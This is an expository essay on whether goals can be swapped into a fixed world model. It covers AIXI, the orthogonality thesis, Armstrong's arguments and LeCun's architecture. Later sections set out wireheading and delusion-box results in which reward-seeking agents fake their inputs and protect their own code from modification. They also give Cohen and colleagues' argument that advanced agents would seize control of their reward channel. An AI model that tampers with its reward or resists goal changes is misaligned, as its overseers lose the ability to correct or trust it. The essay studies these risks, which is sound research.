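# Whether goals can be swapped freely into a fixed general world model

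## What a world model, a goal and a planner are, and how AIXI joins them

AI theorists often divide an agent, which is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, into a world model, a goal and a planner. The world model predicts the results of the agent's actions, the goal determines which outcomes count as better, and the planner uses both to choose actions. On this picture, an engineer could replace the goal without changing the world model. Whether real or even ideal agents work this way bears on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The thesis would be easy to believe if one world model served every goal equally well.

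Much of the argument depends on AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI combines a universal predictor with a planner that maximises reward. No computer can run it exactly, but its definition fits on one line, so readers can check where the goal appears and what else would have to change if the goal changed.

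### The parts of an agent

A taxi driver can illustrate these terms. Her world model is her knowledge of the city, including where each turn leads and how badly the ring road clogs at five. Her planner is the way she works out a route. At each junction she receives a *percept*, which is what she sees through the windscreen and any money a passenger hands her at that moment. The money is her *reward*, a number that she receives at every step and that is usually zero. She tries to make the total reward as large as possible. Her *history* is all the turns she has taken and percepts she has received, in order. A *utility function* is a rule that scores whole histories or states of the world. One such rule adds up her fares. Another scores whether she has driven down every street in the city once, which no passenger pays her to do.

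The formal literature uses these words the same way. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), for instance, defines a percept as an observation paired with a reward, and a *policy* as a function from histories to actions. The driver could keep her own score, but Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a practical reason for including reward in what the agent perceives. Humans will eventually be part of the environment with which the agent communicates, and they want to dictate to it, through reward, what is good and what is wrong.

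### AIXI's rule

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ AIXI emits an action $a_k$, and the environment answers with an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. This goes on until cycle $m$, the end of the agent's lifetime. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing the action. With $e_i$ as shorthand for the percept $(o_i, r_i)$, and the subscript $1{:}m$ for everything from cycle 1 to cycle $m$, it reads:

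$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

The last sum is the world model. Each $q$ is a computer program that stands for one way the environment might work. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. Given $q$ and a list of actions, it prints a list of observations and rewards. The condition under the sum keeps only the programs whose output matches the percepts so far and the future percepts the planner is considering. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. This is a form of Ockham's razor, since simpler environments get more weight, though every environment that fits the evidence gets some.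 Chance needs no separate treatment, because a noisy environment amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones. All of AIXI's learning happens in this sum, which drops a program when a percept contradicts it.

The bracket $[r_k+\dots+r_m]$ is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Rewards can be very sparse. In Hutter's chess example, the agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

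The alternating maxima and sums are the planner. Each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might come next, with the weights that the mixture of programs supplies. Each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. They alternate because AIXI will choose its next action only after it has received the next percept, so the result is a branching plan with an answer ready for each thing that might happen. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax. The $\arg\max$ at the front reads off the first action of the best plan. (The weights need not add up to one. Dividing them all by the same number would not change which action comes out on top.)

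How separate are these pieces? Hutter's 2003 account builds the agent in a way that bears directly on the question. Hutter first writes the rule for an agent that already knows the true probabilities of its environment, which he calls $\mu$:

$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;[r_k+\dots+r_m]\cdot\mu(\text{percepts}\mid\text{history, actions})$$

He then obtains AIXI by replacing $\mu$ with $\xi$, the simplicity-weighted mixture over all computable environments. This changes the world model but keeps the goal and the planner the same. Swapping goals would instead mean keeping $\xi$ and replacing the bracketed reward sum. Standard AIXI does not do this, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define a variant that replaces that sum with a utility function on histories.

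### Where the reward sits

The condition under the last sum admits only programs that reproduce the percepts $e_{1:m}$, rewards included. A candidate environment in AIXI therefore predicts both what the camera will show and what will earn reward. The mixture predicts the next reward the same way it predicts the next image. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, explains that the agent starts out knowing neither how the environment works nor what the reward function is, and updates its hypotheses about both.

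This makes the word "goal" ambiguous when people apply it to AIXI. The bracket is the same for every possible AIXI. A designer who wants a chess player instead of a floor cleaner leaves the rule unchanged and changes what gives out the rewards, which the formalism treats as part of the environment. AIXI then has to learn from its percepts that checkmate brings reward. Strictly, the designer sets AIXI's task by placing it in a world that rewards that task, without putting anything about the task into AIXI itself.

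AIXI also assumes a clean boundary between agent and world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what goes wrong without such a boundary, compares AIXI to a man named Alexei playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to consider that he might be one of the objects in it. The survey calls agents like this "dualistic". A robot lacks this separation because its reward channel is a piece of hardware in the same room.

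### One model, two goals

The case for free exchange looks strongest in a small example. An agent stands at a fork. In its world model, going left leads to a red light with probability 0.8 and a blue light with probability 0.2, and going right leads to red with probability 0.3 and blue with probability 0.7. Give the agent the goal "red", which scores a red light 1 and a blue light 0, or the goal "blue", which does the reverse. The expected scores are then:

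| | Go left | Go right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal "red" | 0.8 | 0.3 | left |
| Goal "blue" | 0.2 | 0.7 | right |

Swapping the goal reverses the planner's choice but leaves the four probabilities unchanged. If red is worth $x$ and blue is worth $y$, going left beats going right by $0.8x+0.2y-0.3x-0.7y$, which is $0.5(x-y)$, so the planner goes left whenever red is worth more. The same four probabilities are enough to plan for any way of scoring the lights, but not for a goal such as "the warmer bulb", because the model contains no temperatures.

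In AIXI, the goal enters through the percept, which includes a reward. Suppose the agent knows the four probabilities but not which colour earns a reward of 1, and gives equal weight to "red is rewarded" and "blue is rewarded". Going left has an expected reward of $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$, and going right has the same expected reward, $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.7=0.5$. Say the agent goes left, sees red and receives 1. This refutes "blue is rewarded", and the agent goes left from then on. If the red light had come with a reward of 0, that would have refuted "red is rewarded", and the agent would have gone right from then on. The same starting model serves both goals, as in the table, but here the agent learns its goal from evidence, so after one step the agent that received 1 and the agent that received 0 have different models. Both still give the lights the same probabilities, but they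 expect different rewards from each colour.

### Prior and posterior

Because of that last step, it matters when one compares the world models of agents with different goals. Before AIXI receives any percepts, its weights on environments are the *prior*. These weights depend on the lengths of programs and the choice of the machine $U$, not on the goal. An AIXI that will be rewarded for red and one that will be rewarded for blue therefore start with exactly the same prior.

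After some experience the weights are the *posterior*. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this family, gives the standard update. For an environment $\nu$ with weight $w_\nu$, and a new percept $e=(o,r)$ that follows action $a$:

$$w_\nu \;\leftarrow\; w_\nu\cdot\frac{\nu(e\mid\text{history},a)}{\xi(e\mid\text{history},a)}$$

An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. This formula does not include a goal either. Two agents with identical histories would have identical posteriors even if their goals differed. But their histories would rarely be identical, because an agent's goal affects its actions, and its actions affect what it observes.

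Suppose the agent at the fork has to estimate the probabilities. It uses Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of red in each direction at (reds seen + 1) / (trips made + 2), so both estimates start at 0.5. Its goal is red, it plans one step ahead, and it happens to go left first. It keeps going left as long as its estimate for the left stays above 0.5. After ten trips and eight red lights, that estimate is 9/12, or 0.75, close to the true 0.8. The estimate for the right is still 0.5 because the agent has never gone there. If the goal is now changed to blue, the agent correctly goes right, but it puts the chance of blue there at 0.5 when the true chance is 0.7. If there were a third path it had also never tried, the model would give both untried paths the same estimate, even if one of them was nearly always blue. The old model still works with the new goal, but its estimates are poor for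 paths the old goal gave the agent no reason to try.

AIXI plans much further ahead than this and will explore, but Genewein and colleagues point out that it does not seek novelty for its own sake. It gathers information that raises expected reward and stops once it is certain enough. The convergence theorems have the same limit. Hutter shows that the mixture's predictions approach the true probabilities along the actions the agent takes. He notes that the agent's choices would approach the best ones only if the predictions for the actions it did *not* take converged as well, and he concedes that this fails in some important environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves on-policy value convergence, which means that if the agent's beliefs merge with the truth under the policy it follows, its estimate of that policy's value becomes correct. The guarantee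 does not cover other policies, including those that would suit a different goal.

Later exploration cannot always repair the gap. Hutter describes two worlds in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, with the actions swapped between the worlds. An agent can find out which world it is in only by taking an action that fixes its reward permanently. The prior can also keep an agent ignorant. *AIXIjs* gives a theorem that for any computable policy, there is a universal mixture under which that policy's actions are the only optimal ones, as long as the value of following it stays above some small threshold. A mixture that puts heavy weight on worlds where any departure from the policy ends all reward would have this effect. The agent would never depart from the policy, so it would never learn that doing so would not have ended its reward.

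AIXI therefore uses the same prior for every goal. The posterior would serve every goal equally well only if the agent's history happened to cover what each goal requires.

### Three claims about swapping goals

The claim that goals can be swapped freely may mean any of three things. *Existence* is the claim that for every goal, or nearly every one, some capable agent exists that pursues it. *Interchange* is the claim that one unchanged world model works for every goal. *Retrofit* is the claim that an engineer can change the goal of a trained system without changing anything else in it. Existence could be true and interchange false if each goal needed its own world model. Even if interchange holds for an ideal agent, retrofit could fail for a trained network if the goal isn't stored in a separate part of the network that an engineer can reach.

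Those who think that any goal can be plugged in dispute none of the three claims, although their arguments bear mostly on existence and interchange. Critics who hold that AIXI accepts only signals, and would end up controlling them, dispute existence to the extent that AIXI is supposed to prove it, because an agent that seizes its reward channel is not competently pursuing clean floors. The view that goals about external things depend on the model's own concepts counts against interchange, since a goal about floors needs a model that represents floors. *Embedded Agency* lists a related open problem called "ontological crises", in which an agent discovers that its goal was framed in terms that do not match the real world. People who argue that the objective shapes what a system learns reject interchange for learned models, and therefore retrofit too. The untried path at the fork is a mild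 example of this shaping.

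## The view that any goal can be plugged in

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom presents the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a superintelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

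Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He shows how little this includes with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an imaginary man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because his thesis requires only that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning.

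The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, no amount of knowledge would force an agent to want anything in particular. That would answer the objection that a clever enough machine would discover what is good and then pursue it. Hume's distinction between belief and desire is also close to the distinction between a world model and a goal.

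Bostrom argues that the thesis can hold even if, contrary to Hume, some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become very intelligent without ever forming them. He adds that someone might build a powerful optimiser that has nothing like beliefs or desires and still direct it at any goal. This last suggestion comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the dispute is about whether anyone could direct such a system at any goal.

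Bostrom also limits the thesis to logical possibility. It does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence a goal of their choice, even if they knew how to build one. Some later versions claim even less. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to be that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Two equally intelligent agents with no final goal in common would be enough to make that true, whereas Bostrom's version requires a possible agent for nearly every goal.

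### Armstrong's argument from AIXI

AIXI comes into the debate through Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, who sets out to defend a narrower form of Bostrom's thesis.

Armstrong starts with any goal whose achievement someone can measure, and pairs it with a reward signal. The agent receives reward when it brings about states of the world that fit the goal, and none otherwise. If the goal is clean floors, a dust sensor could give a reward of 1 at every step on which it detects no dust. Armstrong takes AIXI to be the best possible maximiser of reward signals, up to a finite constant. He also points to computable approximations such as AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, and the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is an improvement. "These methods work for whatever reward signal plugged into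 them," he writes.

The computable versions would still need impractical amounts of computing power, so Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like super-agent the task of designing and training an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish the super-agent's goals. If the super-agent would succeed, then such an AI is possible, even though nobody could build the super-agent.

Calling AIXI "best" needs qualification, because its performance depends on the choice of the machine $U$, and a bad choice can tie it to one fixed routine. This doesn't undermine Armstrong's conclusion, because he needs only one very capable reward maximiser for each signal, and a sensible choice of $U$ might provide it.

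His second ideal agent, which does not use rewards, is a supercomputer outside the universe. It knows the laws of physics, computes the future course of events, and advises an obedient agent that is inside the universe and already has the goal.

### What a denier would have to accept

Armstrong then turns the argument round. Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that there is some goal G for which all of the following are true:

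1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited resources, intelligence and time would fail if it tried to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
4. A human society with ample resources and a strong motivation to achieve G could not achieve it.
5. No alien society could either.
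6. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient real-world intelligence to follow G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong finds all seven claims extraordinarily strong, and the fourth contrary to everything we know about human nature. But he acknowledges that the later claims follow from the first and serve to show how strong it is, so a critic who already accepts the first for some class of goals has little more to accept.

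The fourth claim also depends on what it means to have a goal. People will make paperclips all day for a wage, and a society under threat might devote itself to almost anything, but both would stop if the wage or the threat went away. Armstrong uses an informal behavioural test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A society threatened into making paperclips passes this test. Someone who thinks a final goal must be wanted for its own sake would say that the society's goal is to survive and that making paperclips is only a means.

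### The goals Armstrong leaves out

Armstrong says the thesis, "taken literally, is false". One of his counterexamples uses Gödel's theorem, which implies that any sufficiently powerful, consistent formal reasoner leaves some true statement unproved. An agent might want to prove the statement that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove. Other goals refer to intelligence more simply, such as "I want to be much less efficient", or wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. He excludes from the thesis every goal that intrinsically refers to the agent's own level of intelligence.

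He also excludes goals so complex that the agent can't function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that takes the agent twenty years to check what it is. He allows impossible goals, since an agent can try to disprove a law of logic even if it has no chance of succeeding.

With those exclusions, the remaining claim is about "possible states", namely that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. Armstrong says he will not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely over time, which he thinks might be hard even to define. For agents that people could build, he argues for the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains their possible final goals extremely little. He says his results make the stronger thesis more likely for such agents but do not prove it.

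### Goals that refer to the agent itself

The exclusion of self-referring goals may rule out more goals than Armstrong's examples suggest. A robot is part of the world it acts on, so a goal about the world can easily involve some part of the robot. If its goal is for its own world model to show clean floors, the easiest way to achieve this may be to corrupt the model, after which the robot predicts badly and is no longer very intelligent. More capable agents would also be better at reaching and altering their own machinery. High intelligence would then be unstable when combined with a whole class of goals, including many that don't refer to intelligence.

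Defenders can reply that the thesis only asserts possibility, and that a robot about to corrupt its model is, for the moment, still brilliant and still has that goal. Bostrom grants that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and he counts this among the weak constraints on his graph. Armstrong is more cautious and leaves such goals out, partly because he doubts that an agent with that desire could have become intelligent in the first place.

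Another reply is that the robot could build a second machine and give it the goal of keeping the first robot's model showing clean floors. That goal doesn't refer to the second machine, so the second machine can be as intelligent as the robot can make it. This works for any self-referring goal that someone can restate as a goal about the first machine, but it fails if the goal refers to whichever machine is pursuing it.

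The appeal to possibility defends the thesis against these cases, but it leaves the thesis less informative. Knowing that a machine could have had almost any goal for one moment helps very little in working out which goals it could keep as it grows more capable.

### How far the argument reaches

Armstrong mainly argues that for each goal there exists some capable agent that pursues it. The argument's weak point is the pairing of goals with rewards. AIXI maximises the signal from the dust sensor, and a high signal indicates clean floors only as long as the agent has no easier way to get it, such as covering the sensor. Armstrong sets this aside in a footnote, saying that measuring a goal raises subtle issues related to the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols come to refer to things in the world.

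The gap also affects the step where the super-agent designs a feasible machine. A super-agent whose only goal is a high signal would design a machine that keeps the signal high, and that machine need not have any goal involving floors. The version with a supercomputer outside the universe avoids this problem because the obedient agent inside already has the goal. This version requires an agent with goal G, but that is a modest assumption because the agent can be quite unintelligent.

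Armstrong also uses the variety of human goals, without relying on AIXI, to argue that agents with widely varying goals can exist. Humans have pursued an enormous range of goals, and he argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build one with any goal that a single human ever had. He suggests widening the range further by combining agents, or by rewarding one agent for ever more extreme behaviour.

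The argument does not clearly establish *interchange*, the claim that one unchanged model serves every goal. AIXI agents with different rewards share a prior but usually end up with different posteriors. Armstrong calls the thesis "trivially true" for an agent that stores its utility function separately, because a programmer could substitute any other function. He adds that many agents, including neural networks and humans, are not built like that.

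Armstrong's better argument for interchange concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If it were attached to a human-level AI with goal G, that AI could use the Oracle to predict the results of each of its options and pick the one that best achieves G. The pair would then be a superintelligent agent with goal G. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must therefore deny that an Oracle could be built. A critic would have to say that a superintelligence with one of the permitted goals can predict the results of its actions, but would automatically lose this ability if its goal changed.

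Armstrong's argument assumes a lot about the Oracle. The Oracle has to answer questions about whatever G is about, so Armstrong starts with a model that is already rich enough for every goal. The human-level AI also has to think of good options to ask about, and even a plan with twenty yes-or-no decisions has about a million versions. If it instead asks which plan would best achieve G, the Oracle has to do the planning as well as the predicting. Armstrong shows that a sufficiently general predictor would make goals interchangeable, but leaves open whether training produces one.

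*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. A frog may well know far more about flies than about the stars, which is a reason to doubt that its model would serve an astronomer's goals. This is a much weaker objection to the existence claim, since other needs could have led to other knowledge. A critic of that claim would have to show that no process of learning or evolution could produce the agent in question.

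*Retrofit*, the claim that an engineer can change a trained system's goal and nothing else, gets the least support. Armstrong imagines surgery that replaces a charity worker's goal of "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips", but he calls the idea more speculative. He also describes an AI containing a "gun wielder", a simple subroutine that measures progress towards a goal G and punishes the rest of the system when progress stops. This would redirect the system's behaviour but leave its original final goal in place.

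Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. Even if a goal is easy to replace in principle, it might therefore be hard to replace in a capable agent that resists the change.

### A learned model with a separate cost module

The view also appears in engineering. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposes an agent whose world model and objective are separate modules. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module gives each predicted state a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's "discomfort". The actor revises the sequence until the total predicted cost is low, carries out the first action or first few, and plans again.

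The cost of a state $s$ is a weighted sum:

$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

The terms $\mathrm{IC}_i$ are the intrinsic costs, which the designer fixes in advance. They might cover a low battery, a dangerous temperature or the absence of human company. LeCun says in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), "This is where basic behavioral drives and intrinsic motivations reside". The terms $\mathrm{TC}_j$ belong to a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs so that the agent doesn't always have to run its model far ahead. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ for each task.

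For example, a cleaning robot with no critic might minimize the weighted sum of two intrinsic costs, one for energy used and one for dirt left behind. Its world model predicts that a quick clean would use 2 units of energy and leave 5 units of dirt, and that a thorough clean would use 4 and leave 1. With both weights at 1, the totals are 7 for the quick clean and 5 for the thorough one, so the robot cleans thoroughly. If the configurator raises the weight on energy to 3, the predictions stay the same but the totals become 11 and 13, so the robot chooses the quick clean. However, the configurator can only reweight the terms that the designer included, so no setting of these two weights would make the robot take noise into account.

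LeCun's design lets an agent's tasks and subgoals vary, but only within its basic drives. He holds that the intrinsic cost, which defines those drives, must be immutable to prevent an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. He also warns that elaborate reweighting of this cost could make the drives hard to control.

LeCun's configurator adjusts perception and the world model for each task, as well as the cost, so he does not claim that the world model stays exactly the same. He calls it a reasonable hypothesis that a model trained for one environment could serve a range of tasks "with minor changes". In 2022, Meta AI listed how to build and train the configurator as an open question, so the proposal left the part that would switch between goals largely unspecified.

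Two other parts of the design would still reflect an old goal. The critic learns from past intrinsic costs, so if an engineer replaced those costs, its predictions would be wrong until it was retrained. LeCun's agent can also turn plans it has worked out slowly into a fast policy that acts without using the world model or the cost, and this policy would still follow the goal of the original plans. Even in an architecture with a separate component for the objective, an engineer changing the goal would have to retrain or remove these parts.

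LeCun has kept the main division since then. His lecture slides *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) show a world model that feeds its predictions to a task objective and to guardrail objectives, which implement safety constraints. He recommends planning with a model over reinforcement learning, which he would use only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan fails to bring about the predicted outcome. AMI Labs, which he co-founded, similarly says it aims to build systems that plan actions to accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts systems that are safe by design with language models, which he says depend on fine-tuning for safety.

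A small working example comes from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, with LeCun as a co-author. They train a model of about 15 million parameters on recordings of camera images and actions, without any rewards or descriptions of tasks. An encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and a predictor learns to forecast the next embedding from the current one and an action. To set a goal, the user supplies a picture of the desired result, such as a block in its target position. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

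$$\lVert \hat z_H - z_g\rVert^2$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the embedding that the model predicts at the end of the plan and $z_g$ is the embedding of the goal picture. The planner samples many sequences of actions, keeps the best ones and samples again near them. The parameters of the world model stay fixed throughout, so a new goal requires only a new picture. *Reperesentation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) uses the same arrangement, with a separate function that compares the predicted embedding with the goal's.

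This comes closer to interchange than anything in Armstrong's paper, because the model is real and its training data contain no goal. But it covers only a limited range of goals. The formula scores only the final state, so it can specify that a block end up in the corner but not that it be pushed gently along the way. Maes and colleagues also require recordings that sufficiently cover how the environment behaves, much as the agent at the fork needed to have tried both paths. A later section covers how well such models perform on new goals.

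The training method used by Maes and colleagues also shows that accurate prediction is not enough. A model could predict every next embedding perfectly by giving every image the same embedding. Every plan would then appear to end at zero distance from every goal, and the planner would have no basis for choosing between plans. Maes and colleagues prevent this by adding a second term to the training objective, which pushes the embeddings to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. The term is not specific to any goal, but without something like it the model would be useless for all of them.

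Even when a model gives different states different embeddings, the distance between them can be a poor guide to action. If a robot is pressed against a wall and its target is just on the other side, the encoder may give the two positions nearly the same embedding, although the robot would have to go a long way round through a door. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, another paper co-authored by LeCun, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) find that such models' ability to support planning "remains limited". They change the training so that the distance between two embeddings approximates how hard it is to get from one state to the other, and report significantly better planning on simple control tasks. Their model can still accept many different targets, but the training now shapes its representation for a particular use, reaching a given state.

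## The view that a goal defined on percepts becomes a goal of controlling them

Critics of Armstrong's argument hold that a capable agent will often be able to get the reward signal that stands for a goal without achieving the goal. Researchers call it *wireheading* when an agent does this by controlling the signal.

If an agent can wirehead, giving it a different goal may not change its behaviour. In the fork example, a third path could lead to a switch that fixes the reward at 1 whatever light comes on. An agent rewarded for red expects 0.8 from going left, and an agent rewarded for blue expects 0.7 from going right. Once they are sure how the switch works, both expect 1 from the third path, so both take it, even though the designer set them different tasks.

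### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this problem with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before it receives them. The box sits between the agent and the ordinary world, which they call the inner environment. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a small program $d_t$ for the box to run. If the inner environment produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

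$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first, the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that there is a box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to give the box as high a probability as the argument requires.

They give the box to four agents modelled on AIXI. All four use the same prior and planner, and differ only in their utility functions and in how much weight they give to each future step. This amounts to plugging different goals into one starting model.

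The reward-seeking agent programs the box to replace its reward with 1, the highest possible value. It can leave the rest of each observation unchanged, so it still receives accurate information about the world.

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward. Its utility is 1 when its observations meet some condition, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose that three observations in a row would meet the condition, but producing them without the box takes ten actions. If $P$ is the probability that the box exists, using it to fake the observations has an expected utility of at least $P\cdot2^{-3}$, while working without it has at most $2^{-10}$. The agent will therefore use the box if $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%. Removing the reward signal does not prevent this, because the goal is still a condition on what the agent observes.

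The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input, so it makes the box output something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros. The agent makes fewer mistakes in learning that the box exists than in learning how the complicated world behind it works, so it switches to fake inputs before it has finished learning about the real ones.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Fake observations don't help, because any environment with a box would return the same ones. To find out which of those environments is the real one, the agent has to look at the inner environment, so it avoids constant use of the box.

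Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and give full proofs only where they can. Their claim about the knowledge-seeker covers only a version that already knows the true environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but such an agent would be of little use to someone who wants it to clean floors. Experiments in *AIXIjs* found that two agents that seek unpredictable observations got stuck on a source of random noise and stopped exploring. A third agent, which sought to gain information about its environment, explored normally.

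### When the reward-seeker turns to the box

Ring and Orseau also derive how sure the reward-seeking agent must be that the box exists before it uses it. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let $r$ be the average reward the agent expects without the box, in a world that has one. Using the box is worth at least $P\cdot1$, since the reward is 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most

$$P\,r+(1-P)\cdot1$$

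The second term is generous to honest work, because it assumes that the agent would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

$$P>P\,r+(1-P),\qquad\text{which rearranges to}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71, for an agent that averages 0.6 without the box, and 1/1.1, or about 0.91, for one that averages 0.9. Agents that already do well need to be surer because they have less to gain. But for any $r$ below 1 the threshold is also below 1, so enough evidence for the box will always raise the agent's confidence above it.

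These figures are upper limits, so the agent may switch sooner. If honest work would earn $r$ with or without a box, the agent would use the box once $P$ exceeded $r$, at 0.6 and 0.9. Ring and Orseau add that the Gödel machine, one of the computable agents Armstrong cites, would not avoid the box either.

*AIXIjs* includes a small demonstration in which an agent searches a maze of tiles for a dispenser that gives out rewards. One tile lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every later percept carries the largest reward the program can handle, about $10^{16}$. The agent plans six steps ahead, and once this tile is within six steps, it abandons the search and heads straight for the tile. After that, every action brings the same reward, and the agent does nothing useful. Since the agent heads for the tile before ever standing on it, its model must already predict what the tile does. The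 demonstration shows what a reward maximiser chooses when it knows of such an opportunity, but not how it would discover one.

### Why the agent then guards itself

An agent with a working delusion box can gain little except more time using it. To study this, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. They then define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

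They compare the survival agent with the reward-seeker in a special case. The environment can either leave the reward-seeker's code alone or replace it with that of a "simpleton", which repeats one action forever and makes the box output 0. The reward-seeker can fake its reward and still receive true information about the world. With its original code, it does best by setting its reward to 1 at every step, but with the simpleton's code its reward is always 0. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function, so both agents have the same best policy.

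The argument applies to an agent that already knows its environment, though Ring and Orseau think a learning agent should end up behaving the same way. If so, an agent rewarded for chess and an agent rewarded for clean floors would both end up protecting their code, regardless of what their rewards originally stood for.

The other agents' goals are harder to reduce to survival. The goal-seeker might first look for a safe place, by hiding or by eliminating threats, and only then use the box. The prediction-seeker has to look at the real world to notice danger, but it makes prediction errors when it does. The knowledge-seeker also has to survive, but survival isn't enough to meet its goal because an intact agent can still fail to learn anything.

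### The message and what it refers to

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has found its box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to look for one. They find that an agent that learns about its goal from observations can never separate the message from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward to show that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

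Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in their Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit the past rewards perfectly.

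The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1, the agent receives 1. This refutes the distal hypothesis, and from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees. In AIXI's terms, the test eliminates every program that ties the reward to the number on the box.

The test cannot rule out the hypothesis that rewards are whatever comes through the camera, because every reward reaches the agent that way. A trainer might try to contradict it by covering the camera and pressing a button to signal that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen considers this in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and points out that the agent could still believe that its reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This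 version is more complicated, however, and he thinks it is worth investigating whether trainers could make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that an agent would never consider it.

### The assumptions behind the argument

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen discusses one by one in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
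2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing what it could learn from an action against what the action costs.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably manage it.
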